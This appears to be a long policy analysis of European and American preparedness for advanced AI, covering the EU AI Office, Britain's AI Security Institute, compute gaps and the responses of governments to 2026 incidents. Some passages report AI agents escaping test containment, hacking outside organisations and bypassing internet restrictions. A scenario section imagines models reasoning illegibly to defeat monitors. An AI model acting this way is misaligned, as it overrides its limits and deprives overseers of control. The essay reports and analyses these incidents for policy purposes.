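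These points answer objections to AGI more than they directly support it. A thousandfold increase in training could produce a model that is superb at mathematics but still can't run a shop. The scientists who asked von der Leyen to retract her forecast would call the exercise speculation, and they have a point about the date. But how much evidence a government needs depends on what it plans to do. A government that sees a one-in-ten chance of AGI before 2040 could reasonably pay for a six-month study of the consequences while refusing to spend hundreds of billions of euros on data centres.

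### What AGI could do to Europe's position

A country with AGI could automate much of its work and research, outgrow its rivals economically and use its wealth to gain influence. Its armed forces could plan faster and operate large fleets of autonomous weapons. Negele and colleagues expect rivals to respond with export controls or cyberattacks, and they warn that sudden job losses could cause unrest at home. They also fear that terrorists could use AGI to build weapons of mass destruction and that AI could pursue goals of its own. Europe would face all this while depending on the United States for military protection, energy and digital services, and while there is a war on its eastern border.

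The evidence for these effects is weaker than the evidence about timing. Nobody has observed an economy with AGI, and Negele and colleagues mostly collect and sort other people's arguments. The political argument has better support, because governments already use AI technology to put pressure on one another, even without AGI. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The American government believed that AI matters and pressed the Dutch government to block exports of these machines to China. The Dutch government did so, which slowed Chinese chipmaking considerably.

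### Who in the EU follows frontier models

Negele and colleagues find that continental governments are poorly equipped to follow frontier AI on their own, and they present Britain's AI Security Institute as a model. The institute started in 2023 with £100 million (about €113 million) and exemptions from the usual civil-service rules on hiring and pay. It recruited a team of leading researchers within three months, and in 2025 the government pledged another £240 million. One of its teams tracks warning signs in AI progress and briefs decision-makers. Negele and colleagues estimate that the institute and its parent ministry have at least 300 people working on AI policy or following the technology. Their estimate comes from an unnamed government source because Britain has not published a figure.

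The EU's AI Office started with €46 million. Negele and colleagues compare this with the British £100 million and find it especially low for a body with a much larger territory. Territory matters less than they suggest, since testing a model costs the same whether the results protect 70 million people or 450 million. A better reason to expect a bigger budget is that the AI Office also has to enforce a law. Britain clearly started with more money, but the two starting budgets may cover different periods, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

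The AI Office had trouble hiring at first. In 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, it had more than 125 staff but no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. It did attract some well-known specialists, including one from Google and one from the British institute. By mid-2026, according to the Commission's Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, it had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the safety unit, most of them from technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). An Oxford professor, Alessandro Abate, has since become chief scientific adviser.

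Only some of the 140 supervise frontier models. According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, the compliance unit and the unit for the risks of the most advanced models had a total of 71 people in August 2026, and the Commission expected to add about 40 posts in 2027. That would bring the total to about 111. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain campaigns for strict enforcement and may count the jobs differently, but even a less demanding critic could worry that 71 people supervise every general-purpose model on the EU market.

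The office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, appointed in June 2026, which can alert it to dangers from general-purpose models. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel helped to write questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped containment. The panel first met in person on 23 November, when its members were still deciding what to work on in areas such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, also studies AI, among many other subjects.

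The EU has stronger legal powers over AI companies than Britain does. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models and, if the answers are inadequate, evaluate a model itself, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. Before that, the EU relied on companies' goodwill, as when Anthropic offered its Mythos model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The British institute has wide access to leading American models, but no comparable law requires companies to grant that access, so a company could withdraw it. Negele and colleagues themselves call the AI Office's mandate globally unique. These powers are hard to reconcile with the idea that Europe failed to notice the arrival of general-purpose AI.

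A right to evaluate a model is of little use without people who can do it. In November 2026 Pour Demain and two other groups wrote to EU leaders that the AI Act's most demanding duties rely on what companies declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, for instance on computing power and test results. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises the letter and reports that the AI Office had just briefed one of its advisory bodies on AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The most alarmed forecasters worry most about the last of these, so the office is at least watching the right things, though it is harder to tell from outside how well it judges them.

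National governments on the continent are less equipped than Britain's. France has grouped several existing bodies into an institute called INESIA, which may work on national security. Its critics say it lacks the British institute's stable budget and freedom to hire, and that its members may compete with one another. When Negele and colleagues wrote, Germany had only small AI units in several ministries instead of such an institute, and did not take part in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Germany has some indirect representation there because, according to the OECD, the AI Office represents the Commission. But the AI Office has no mandate for defence or national security, which remain with the member states. If a new model changed what a hostile army or intelligence service could do, Germany would therefore have to work out the consequences largely by itself.

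Negele and colleagues finished their review before the AI Office had its enforcement powers, scientific panel or chief scientific adviser. Their conclusion that the EU knows too little is therefore weaker now, though still persuasive on money and staff. It also concerns only the EU and Britain. The best-equipped institute they describe is in Europe, but they give no budget or staff numbers for CAISI, the American institute, so their evidence doesn't show whether the US government is better informed than the EU.

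### Computing power, models and talent

The gap with the United States is much easier to see in industry. The table combines several of the measures that Negele and colleagues use:

| | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI computing power | about 75% | 14% | nearly 5% (EU) |
| Where top AI researchers worked, 2022 | more than half | about 12% | 8% in continental Europe, 8% in Britain |
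| Notable AI models, 2024 | 40 | 15 | 3, not counting Google DeepMind |

The computing figures come from a dataset that covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputers and over-represents government-owned ones. These make up much of Europe's capacity, so the true European share could well be lower than 5 per cent. Europe is unlikely to catch up soon. Even the planned tripling of the EU's data-centre capacity may not narrow the gap, because American capacity may also triple between 2023 and 2027.

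The talent figures are less bleak than critics usually suggest. In 2022, more researchers who publish at the most selective AI conferences worked in Britain and continental Europe combined than in China. Several EU countries also have more AI specialists per head than the United States. The EU trains many good researchers, but a lot of them leave for American companies, and those who stay are scattered among many small centres. Employers looking for advanced AI engineers in the EU have fewer than 0.63 qualified candidates per vacancy.

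Negele and colleagues estimate that European models are 6 to 12 months behind the best American and Chinese ones. The delay looks longer on Epoch AI's index, where Mistral's model of April 2026 scored about the same as OpenAI's o1 had 16 months earlier. The two estimates use different tests, so the longer one may not mean that the gap has widened. Even a short delay has been expensive. By June 2025 OpenAI's revenue was running at $10 billion a year, while Mistral expected $60 million for all of 2025. Negele and colleagues fear that using AI to build better AI will make the leaders even harder to catch.

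High costs and scarce capital explain part of this. Industrial electricity in the EU cost 158 per cent more than in the United States in 2023. Permits for a new data centre take about four years on average. In the first half of 2024, EU start-ups received about 6 per cent of global investment in AI start-ups. The EU was mobilising around €30 billion for seven "AI gigafactories" by November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. Large American cloud companies had announced nearly €300 billion of data-centre investment in 2025 alone.

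ASML gives Europe some bargaining power, but Negele and colleagues expect less from it than many Europeans do. The company depends on American technology and has a large American workforce, so the US government can restrict its exports too. Cutting off China completely would speed up Chinese efforts to build rival machines. Export controls are also mainly a national responsibility, so the Netherlands would have to take most of the risk on behalf of everyone else.

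These figures show a weak industry more than ignorant institutions. IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026) reports that fifty-nine founders and scientists, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the economist Philippe Aghion, asked EU leaders in November 2026 for a large AI budget. Their argument is about capital and computing power and doesn't depend on a forecast of AGI. In their letter, the signatories also want EU institutions to favour European AI providers when they buy, which would benefit the founders among them.

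### Would adopting other people's models be enough?

Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, worries instead that Europe will be slow to adopt AI, as it was with earlier digital technology. In *The transformative power of AI*, Lagarde (2025) told a conference in Bratislava that Europe had already missed its chance to be a first mover in AI. She wanted it to become a "strong second mover" by getting companies across the economy to use the leading models quickly, rather than by trying to build better ones.

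She based her estimates of what is at stake on history. If AI spreads as electricity did in the 1920s, it could add about 1.3 percentage points a year to European productivity growth. If it resembles the American digital boom of the late 1990s, the gain would be closer to 0.8 points. Over ten years, these rates would leave productivity roughly 14 or 8 per cent higher than otherwise. Europe would gain a great deal in either case, even without AI that matches people at most work. She also recalled that electricity took around thirty years to have a clear effect across the economy, which is a reason to doubt that even AGI would suddenly overturn the global balance of power.

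Lagarde was warning about the future more than describing a present failure. In the same speech she said that European firms were adopting generative AI on a scale similar to American ones, while Negele and colleagues say the evidence on adoption is mixed and Europe is probably somewhat behind. Lagarde said high energy costs, inconsistent rules and divided capital markets put Europe at risk of falling further behind. The founders who signed the November letter and the Centre for Future Generations have much the same complaints, though they want to use the money differently.

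This strategy, like von der Leyen's, is vulnerable because the supplier or the American government can cut off access. Lagarde saw the problem and asked for a minimum of European computing capacity, more than one supplier for critical parts, and common standards that would let customers switch between models. These measures would help if a supplier raised prices. They would help less if Washington restricted all American frontier models at once, because the remaining choices would be Chinese models or weaker European ones. Weaker models would still be good enough for a great deal of work, but they would be a poor substitute in cyber defence, where the attacker may have the best model available.

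### The proposed AGI preparedness report

Negele and colleagues want the President of the European Commission to order a report on AGI preparedness, modelled on the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank. It would cover how Europe can profit from AGI without losing its independence, how its institutions and societies can prepare for rapid change, and how it can help keep the world stable. They want a small team of experts to finish it within about six months, under a lead author with technical credibility and the highest political standing. The lead author would present it to the European Council, where the heads of government meet.

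They prefer a report to a list of measures because the EU could make a serious mistake either by spending too early on the wrong infrastructure or by waiting and losing access to models it needs. Shared assumptions would also help, since AI policy in the EU is spread across many Commission departments and 27 national governments, and the governments alone are responsible for defence and intelligence.

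This request is modest, and it is reasonable even if AGI is unlikely before 2040. But Europe may already have enough reports. Draghi had described the EU's divided capital markets and lack of risk capital in great detail, and the Centre for Future Generations still treats both problems as unsolved. EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI only in November 2026, at an informal meeting in Dublin, nearly a year after Negele and colleagues published their proposal. Around the same time, Uuk reports, the AI Board, where member states coordinate their work on the AI Act, heard a presentation of a "Transformative AI Strategy for Europe" from one of its authors. It is unclear whether this strategy has the political backing that Draghi had.

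### Policies for five different futures

The Centre for Future Generations has also suggested policies, starting from five futures it had described in *Advanced AI Possible Futures*. In "Plateau", progress slows and Europe catches up. In "Big AI", a few companies dominate. In "Arms Race", the United States and China compete. In "Diplomacy", an accident or a credible warning pushes governments to cooperate. In "Takeoff", AI automates its own development.

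Evaluators for the Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* judged more than 40 possible policies on their urgency, political feasibility, difficulty and likely effectiveness in each future scenario. They also named their ten favourites. This narrowed the list to 20 policies. The six most urgent are a single EU capital market, AI experts in government at close to industry pay, special zones with faster permits for data centres, AI-based cyber defence for critical infrastructure, research into making models harder to misuse, and basic research on AI safety.

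This method handles disagreement about AGI better than any single forecast could. A minister who expects a plateau and one who expects a takeoff can both support hiring experts, the first to supervise models already in use and the second to get early warning. However, the scores are opinions about futures that the Centre invented, and nobody can check them against events. The top-ranked policy, the single capital market, is also rated the least politically feasible and the most difficult.

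The Centre also says that the policies depend on one another, and warns that carrying out only some of them risks producing fragments that can't compete with rival powers. This seems exaggerated, since better cyber defence for hospitals would be useful even if pension funds in different European countries continued to follow different rules. If the policies did all depend on one another, the plan would be fragile however well each policy did by itself, because its most urgent part is the least feasible.

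### *Europe 2031*

*Europe 2031* follows two fictional Europeans, a Commission official who tries to make her superiors take AI seriously and a founder who moves to Silicon Valley. It opens with real events of 2025 and early 2026. Europeans conclude from DeepSeek's cheap Chinese model that computing power hardly matters, and from the disappointing launch of GPT-5 that AI is a bubble. Data-protection rules keep most civil servants away from the best models. Then Anthropic withholds Mythos from the public, and Europe finds that it has little to offer in exchange for access. The story continues into an imagined future:

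- **2027:** Criminals use a freely available model as capable as Mythos for a wave of ransomware. It hits hardest the organisations that have already switched to weaker European AI because Germany and France plan to require it. The United States and China ban open frontier models, and Europe becomes still more dependent on closed American ones.
- **2028:** AI stops reasoning in language that people can read, which ruins the tools regulators rely on. Washington makes the Netherlands stop selling ASML's older machines to China, and Europe gets nothing in return.
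- **2029:** Computing power runs short. The United States rations frontier AI by country and halves what most of Europe can get from American cloud companies. EU governments fail to agree on trade retaliation, and European growth falls far behind.
- **2030:** Competitors with better AI drive European firms out of business. The leading American AI company buys struggling carmakers and turns their plants into robot factories. Unemployment and French debt rise, and the euro comes under pressure.
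- **2031:** Washington demands control of ASML. Europe can become an American protectorate, side with China or decline alone.

*Europe 2031* includes a statement that it is not a prediction, and simple arithmetic shows why. If each of the five yearly steps had a 70 per cent chance of happening, given the steps before it, the chance of the whole chain would be 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. Most people would probably give some of the steps, such as the American demand for ASML, much less than 70 per cent. Each added detail makes the story less likely, even though it makes the story feel more plausible. But Europe could lose control over its access to AI in many ways that the story leaves out, so the low probability of this path doesn't show that the overall risk is low.

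The story is better at showing how sensible decisions can combine badly. In it, buying European AI to become independent leads to relying on a product that fails to stop an attack. This is a useful challenge to the 59 founders and scientists who want EU institutions to favour European providers, but it isn't evidence against their position, because the story's writers chose which product would fail.

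*Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that the American government ordered the suspension of access to Fable within two days of the story's release. In the story, restrictions like that reach Europe in 2029. The early suspension made the story look less far-fetched and supports the warning that access depends on Washington. It isn't evidence for the later steps, such as the collapse of European carmakers, which would require many further events.

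Some of the story's account of the recent past is doubtful too. It describes civil servants who can't use the best AI. That may be true of many national ministries, but the dispute over the ChatGPT link showed that the Commission's staff do use AI at work. Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute told Schaefer that it was unfair to portray EU policymakers as out of touch. They may not be engineers, he said, but they understand the technology well. Nicole Lemke, by contrast, recognised the European habit of assuming that "our system is somehow 'better'" than the American one.

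Commentators have objected more to the recommendations than to the plot. *Europe 2031* calls for tens of gigawatts of computing power in Europe, much of it built with American companies, and for an alliance with countries such as Britain, Canada and Japan. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, thinks spending public money on partnerships with American companies would create a false sense of security. He would rather build on Europe's strengths in chipmaking machines, chip packaging and specialised models. Risto Uuk objects that copying the American race for ever larger autonomous models would be dangerous.

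Juijn replies that few European companies can build data centres at the necessary scale, and that in an emergency Europe could cut the power to an American data centre on European soil. His argument is more persuasive as a case for deterrence than as a way to keep hospitals running, because cutting the power would also stop the AI model they rely on.

### Is the United States better prepared?

Negele and colleagues count computing power, capital and talent as part of preparedness, so the United States scores well almost by definition. But a country can own most of the world's AI chips and still have no plan for mass unemployment or for a model that escapes control. The dangers Negele and colleagues list, from sudden job losses to AI with goals of its own, would threaten Americans too.

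Europe may even be ahead in some respects. The AI Office can legally require frontier developers to answer its questions. *Europe 2031* recommends Denmark's labour market system, which makes it easy for companies to dismiss people and then supports and retrains the workers who lose their jobs. Other European countries could study how this system works without waiting for AGI.

The American government has direct influence over the companies, which European governments lack. It could change within days who was allowed to use Fable, while the French and the Germans could only react. This influence matters for almost everything a government might want to do in an emergency, including slowing development down. However, it does not establish whether American officials understand AI better than their European counterparts.

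### Gaps that matter even if AGI is far off

A shortage of AI expertise in government would be a problem even if AI progress stopped tomorrow. Companies have already released models that help hackers, and the AI Act requires their providers to reduce the dangers. An official who can't test a model has to rely on the provider's own account of how well it has reduced them. Access for cyber defenders is just as urgent, because criminals and hostile states will not wait for AGI before they attack a power grid. The missing link between the AI Office and national security and Germany's lack of an institute would also be problems without further progress.

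Expensive electricity, slow permits and divided capital markets hurt Europe however fast AI progresses, and they also hurt steelmakers and biotechnology firms. In the "Plateau" future, these problems might matter more than the ability to build frontier models, because countries would compete mainly on how well they use AI.

The case for matching American computing power, or for owning a company at the frontier, depends much more on the forecasts. If AI improves slowly, a year-old model will do most jobs nearly as well as a new one, and Europe can buy computing power when prices fall. If AI begins to automate its own development, Europe could find a one-year delay impossible to make up. A government unsure which will happen has reason to prepare sites, permits and grid connections for data centres, because these take years, and to delay the most expensive chip orders, because chips lose value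 quickly.

Expertise is by far the cheapest of these gaps to close. A starting budget the size of the British institute's would be less than 0.5% of the €30 billion the EU is mobilising for gigafactories. Negele and colleagues think that Europe has enough qualified people and that the obstacle is political will. The Commission's pay scales and slow hiring are part of that obstacle, and Britain exempted its institute from the equivalent rules.

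## What governments did as AI capabilities rose in 2026

A government's decisions are usually better evidence of what it expects from AI than its speeches, because decisions require money, time or political goodwill. But they can still mislead, because lawmakers often set the date a new power takes effect years in advance. The power can then look like a response to a recent incident when the two are unrelated.

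Three events in 2026 put governments under pressure to act. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company kept it from the general public. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three other organisations. In September the heads of several AI companies called for slower AI development, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The last column of the table shows whether a government had planned each action before the Mythos announcement.

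| 2026 | What happened | Planned before April? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | California's law on frontier developers takes effect | Yes, since 2025 |
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos | |
| 12 June | The US government restricts foreign access to Mythos and Fable | No |
| July | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose the hacks | |
| 27 July | The EU postpones the AI Act's high-risk duties | Yes, since 2025 |
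| 2 August | The AI Office's enforcement powers take effect | Yes, since 2024 |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information | Partly |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | |
| 25 September | The United States announces an AI dialogue with China | Unclear |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a voluntary accord with the White House | Probably not |
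| 12 October | Britain announces that it can again test new models before release | No |
| October and November | The AI Office questions OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacks | No |
| 30 November | The British prime minister announces an AI Cabinet Committee | No |

### Why the EU waited five months for Mythos

In April Anthropic gave about 40 organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Google, access to its Mythos model, but the EU had no access. According to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute was the only one of them outside the United States. Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos* adds that the institute had evaluated the model before its release, and that Anthropic was working with the American government to test Mythos and use it in sensitive departments.

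European politicians reacted within weeks. In May, thirty members of the European Parliament asked for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to be able to test the new models. Commission officials went to San Francisco to negotiate, and on 1 June the Commission confirmed that Anthropic had offered ENISA access. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that Mythos was not an isolated case and that a new wave of powerful models was coming. Mythos's successor, Mythos 5, was out by 12 June.

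The two sides then spent months negotiating the terms. One open question was how much access Anthropic would get to EU computer systems while ENISA used its model, a reasonable concern for a cybersecurity agency. The American restrictions of 12 June made the negotiations harder. The US government later eased them, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained uncertain. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released nine days earlier.

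European authorities outside Britain therefore lacked access to the most important new model during the months when defenders had most to learn from it. The Commission asked for access early and for the right reason, so ignorance is a poor explanation, but it couldn't make Anthropic or the White House agree. A less forgiving explanation is that the EU could have spent three years building an institute that developers were used to working with, as Britain had.

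OpenAI was quicker than Anthropic to give ENISA access to its models. The agency got access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models in July after months of requests, according to Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités*. ENISA used them to find four flaws in the code of an EU project. The most serious could have let an attacker take over an account by reusing an old recovery link. France and Germany have similar agreements with OpenAI, and Poland's computer emergency team used OpenAI models to find six flaws in the software of a widely used brand of router. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, ENISA got access about a week later, according to TecnoAndroid's *Mythos 5 di Anthropic sotto esame ENISA*.

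ENISA's access to Mythos seems to rest on Anthropic's goodwill rather than on the AI Act's powers over powerful models, although TecnoAndroid describes ENISA's work as one of the first practical uses of those powers. Anthropic made its offer two months before the powers took effect, and Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with the company. The AI Office, not ENISA, enforces the Act. Anthropic or the American government could end the access. Vincent Strubel, who heads the French cybersecurity agency, told Clubic in June that certifying cloud services protects against some uses of a "kill switch" but cannot guarantee access to a technology whose export a government has blocked.

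ENISA can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, because anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. Its director, Juhan Lepassaar, has confirmed that it tests Chinese open-weight models, according to Webtekno's *AB Siber Ajansı'nın Çinli Yapay Zekâ Modellerini Gizlice Test Ettiği Ortaya Çıktı*. The agency runs them on machines with no internet connection. This gives the EU direct experience of what criminals can freely obtain, but it does not replace access to the strongest American models.

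### How the EU used its new powers after the hacks

The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August, days after Anthropic's disclosure, but EU lawmakers had chosen that date in 2024. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models and restrict their availability (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In extreme cases, it can have a model withdrawn or recalled.

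How quickly the office used these powers is better evidence of what it understood. Mondaq's account dates the first requests for information to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date must be right for at least some of them, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had already used its powers that week. The office therefore waited about three weeks, during the Brussels summer break.

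The letters were a mild legal step, and it is not entirely clear how binding they were. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, and Euractiv also writes that companies must answer them. But the office titled the August letters "Simple request for information", and according to Euractiv, a company that ignores a first request risks a fine only after the Commission has sent a second.

The requests were also only partly about safety. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) links the summer's incidents to requests sent to more than thirty companies. Mondaq shows that these companies received questions about copyright and training data, which the office would have had reason to ask even if no agent had escaped. The safety questions went to a smaller group, some of the developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen,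 the Commission's Executive Vice-President responsible for technology, said they covered how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside testers and how they monitor a model after release. She did not name the recipients, but said some developers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

The AI Office began asking specific questions about the hacks in October. Virkkunen convened the office's scientific panel on 9 October and spoke of incidents involving agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The office then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, and on 6 November it sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been and which had affected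 Europe. Uuk reports that it also asked about signs that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. That question concerns a broader problem than the hacks, so someone in the office is following the technical debate.

Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). This is an embarrassing admission for a regulator to which companies must report serious incidents. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. If so, a better-staffed AI Office would still have missed some of these incidents, because nobody had noticed them in time to report them.

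There is also a legal dispute over whether the AI Act applies at all. The agents escaped while the companies were testing them, and some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*; Punto Informatico). A Commission official replied that the office will not enforce the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, which he said happened with Hugging Face. Under this interpretation, a company could neglect its precautions for months, and the Act would begin to apply only when something went wrong.

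The Commission may have a stronger argument. The Act requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks from developing them, as KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) points out. Failing to foresee the escape could breach this duty even if the escape harmed nobody in the EU. Unnamed people familiar with the matter, cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, also describe the incidents as a possible failure of risk assessment during internal research.

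According to the same people, the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December, though it may wait until January. It received their latest replies on 24 November, and its spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing them. Proceedings in December would begin about five months after the attack on Hugging Face. That would be fast for a competition case, but AI moves faster, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since the attack. The Commission has shown that it will penalise large American companies. In July it fined Google €890 million under a different digital law, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

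### American investigations and state laws

Much of the American response to the hacks also came from existing laws and investigations. Since January, California's SB 53 has required the largest frontier AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Both states acted before anyone outside Anthropic had heard of Mythos, so their lawmakers anticipated the problem at least as well as the EU's did. But California can fine a company at most $1 million per violation, while the EU could fine a company with a yearly turnover of $10 billion up to $300 million.

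At the end of September, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed that the agency, which enforces American consumer and competition law, was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so that disclosure cannot have caused it. Virkkunen told the journalists in Lisbon that several American states were also investigating.

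The EU and the United States are more alike than their leaders' speeches suggest. Both had written rules for frontier developers before 2026, and both began questioning the companies within months of the hacks. The main difference is that the EU can apply one law to every provider in 27 countries, while Congress has passed no comparable law and the states have filled part of the gap.

### What governments did when the laboratories slowed down

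OpenAI's pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company said it would stop training, testing and using its most capable models with software tools until it had better safeguards. Four days before the incident, von der Leyen had offered to invite the leading laboratories to talks on slowing down.

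Those talks do not appear to have produced any public agreement on pace by early December. The Commission is also building secure test environments so that it can examine the most advanced models itself, and etailment reports that it was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them by mid-September. Clubic describes a test platform for ENISA that the Joint Research Centre is helping to build. Neither the environments nor the platform seems to have been ready by the autumn. That is late, since the Commission has had the legal right to evaluate models since August and knew in 2024 that it would get it.

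The Commission has since put more effort into diplomacy. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres. Brussels now hopes for a global agreement on AI, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report. Von der Leyen saw an opportunity in working with Congress but expected it to take time. Virkkunen is pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. The campaigners who wrote to EU leaders in November also asked them to support Canada's proposal for an international "Technology Stability Board" for AI.

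The White House rejected binding limits on AI but took two other steps in September. On 25 September it announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue about the technology, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Four days later Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord that commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so it adds little to what a careful company would do anyway. The channel with China could matter more than any European law because the two countries build nearly all frontier models. That would require both governments to use it to report incidents that embarrass them.

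The White House was more forceful about who could see new models. In September its Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with British testers until American authorities had examined them. A senior official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. British officials suspected that American companies were becoming more protectionist. Whatever the motive, Trump's officials acted as if the models were strategically important, even as he called the risk of extinction a hoax. They would have had little reason to examine ordinary software first or keep it from allies.

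### Britain: early warnings and a late response

In April Britain had better access to frontier models than any other European country, but it nearly lost that access in the autumn. Anthropic did not give the AI Security Institute its Mythos 5.1 model before releasing it on 1 September. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, but the White House then made its request, which covered the models that OpenAI and Anthropic released on 22 September.

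On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would again be able to test leading models before their release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report, describes this as a reversal of American policy and says Narayan had lobbied for the change. The institute was already evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Neither Britain nor the EU can be sure of seeing the next model before its release. Asked how long Britain's arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

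Britain also used frontier AI to look for vulnerabilities in its own systems. Narayan said two government pilot projects had found more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, and he announced a task force to protect the government from attacks by rogue AI. These steps responded directly to what Mythos could do and were more practical than most of the diplomacy. The count alone doesn't measure how much safer the government became, since many potential vulnerabilities turn out to be harmless and staff still have to fix the others.

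Britain still has no bill on frontier AI. The government could not agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a broad AI law and a single regulator. Britain has tested more frontier models than the EU but imposed fewer duties on the companies that make them. This may be partly deliberate, because companies that cooperate voluntarily could become less willing if the government threatened them with fines.

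The prime minister, Andy Burnham, took charge of the issue only at the end of November. When he took office in July, AI seemed "largely peripheral" to him, according to the Financial Times, as quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026). This changed because a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline and the AI Security Institute (2026) sent him a letter about the growing risks on 29 November. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) reports that the institute called itself "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress but warned that on the current course AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it.

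The next day Burnham told a committee of MPs that he would chair a new AI Cabinet Committee. He said the speed and nature of the attack on the department suggested the hackers had used AI tools, though investigators had not yet established who was responsible. He also said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no breakdown, and organisations may have become more likely to suspect and report AI use after a summer of alarming news. Earlier that month the centre had advised Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026).

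Tom Ough of the online magazine UnHerd thought Burnham might deserve credit for changing his mind, but that taking so long reflected poorly on him. The criticism is fair, and the delay shows that a testing institute can find out what is coming without its government acting on it. The British government's own specialists had examined Mythos in April, but Burnham did not make AI a priority for at least four months after becoming prime minister.

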